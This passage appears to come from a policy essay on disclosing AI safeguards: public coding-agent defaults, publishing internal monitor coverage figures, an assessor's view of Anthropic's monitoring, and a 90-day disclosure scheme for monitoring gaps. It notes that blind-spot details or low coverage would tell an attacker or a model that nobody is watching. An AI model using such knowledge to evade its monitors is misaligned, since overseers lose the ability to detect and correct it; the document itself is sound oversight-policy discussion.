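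Keeping a system's defaults secret protects it less when outsiders can test it. Anyone can install a coding agent and check whether its sandbox is on, and attackers have more reason to check than customers do. Hiding a public product's defaults therefore mostly keeps its customers uninformed. Security engineers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

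Internal monitoring is different because outsiders can't test it, and a list of its blind spots would give an attacker or a model new information. But a company can publish how much the monitor covers without explaining how to switch it off, for example by stating that "the monitor read 0.2% of this traffic in July." Such a low figure would help an attacker, mainly by confirming that nobody is likely to be looking, but raising the coverage is a better remedy than withholding the figure.

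Secrecy also left outsiders with too favourable a picture of Anthropic's monitoring. The withheld examples gave METR a lower opinion of it than the public evidence had. Cotra adds that outsiders can judge whether an assessor is competent and tough only if they can see the evidence behind its conclusions.

Software companies already have a workable compromise for newly found flaws, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. An assessor could do the same for a path the safeguard doesn't cover. The assessor would immediately publish that the gap exists and roughly how much activity it affects, but withhold the details until the company closes the gap or the deadline passes.
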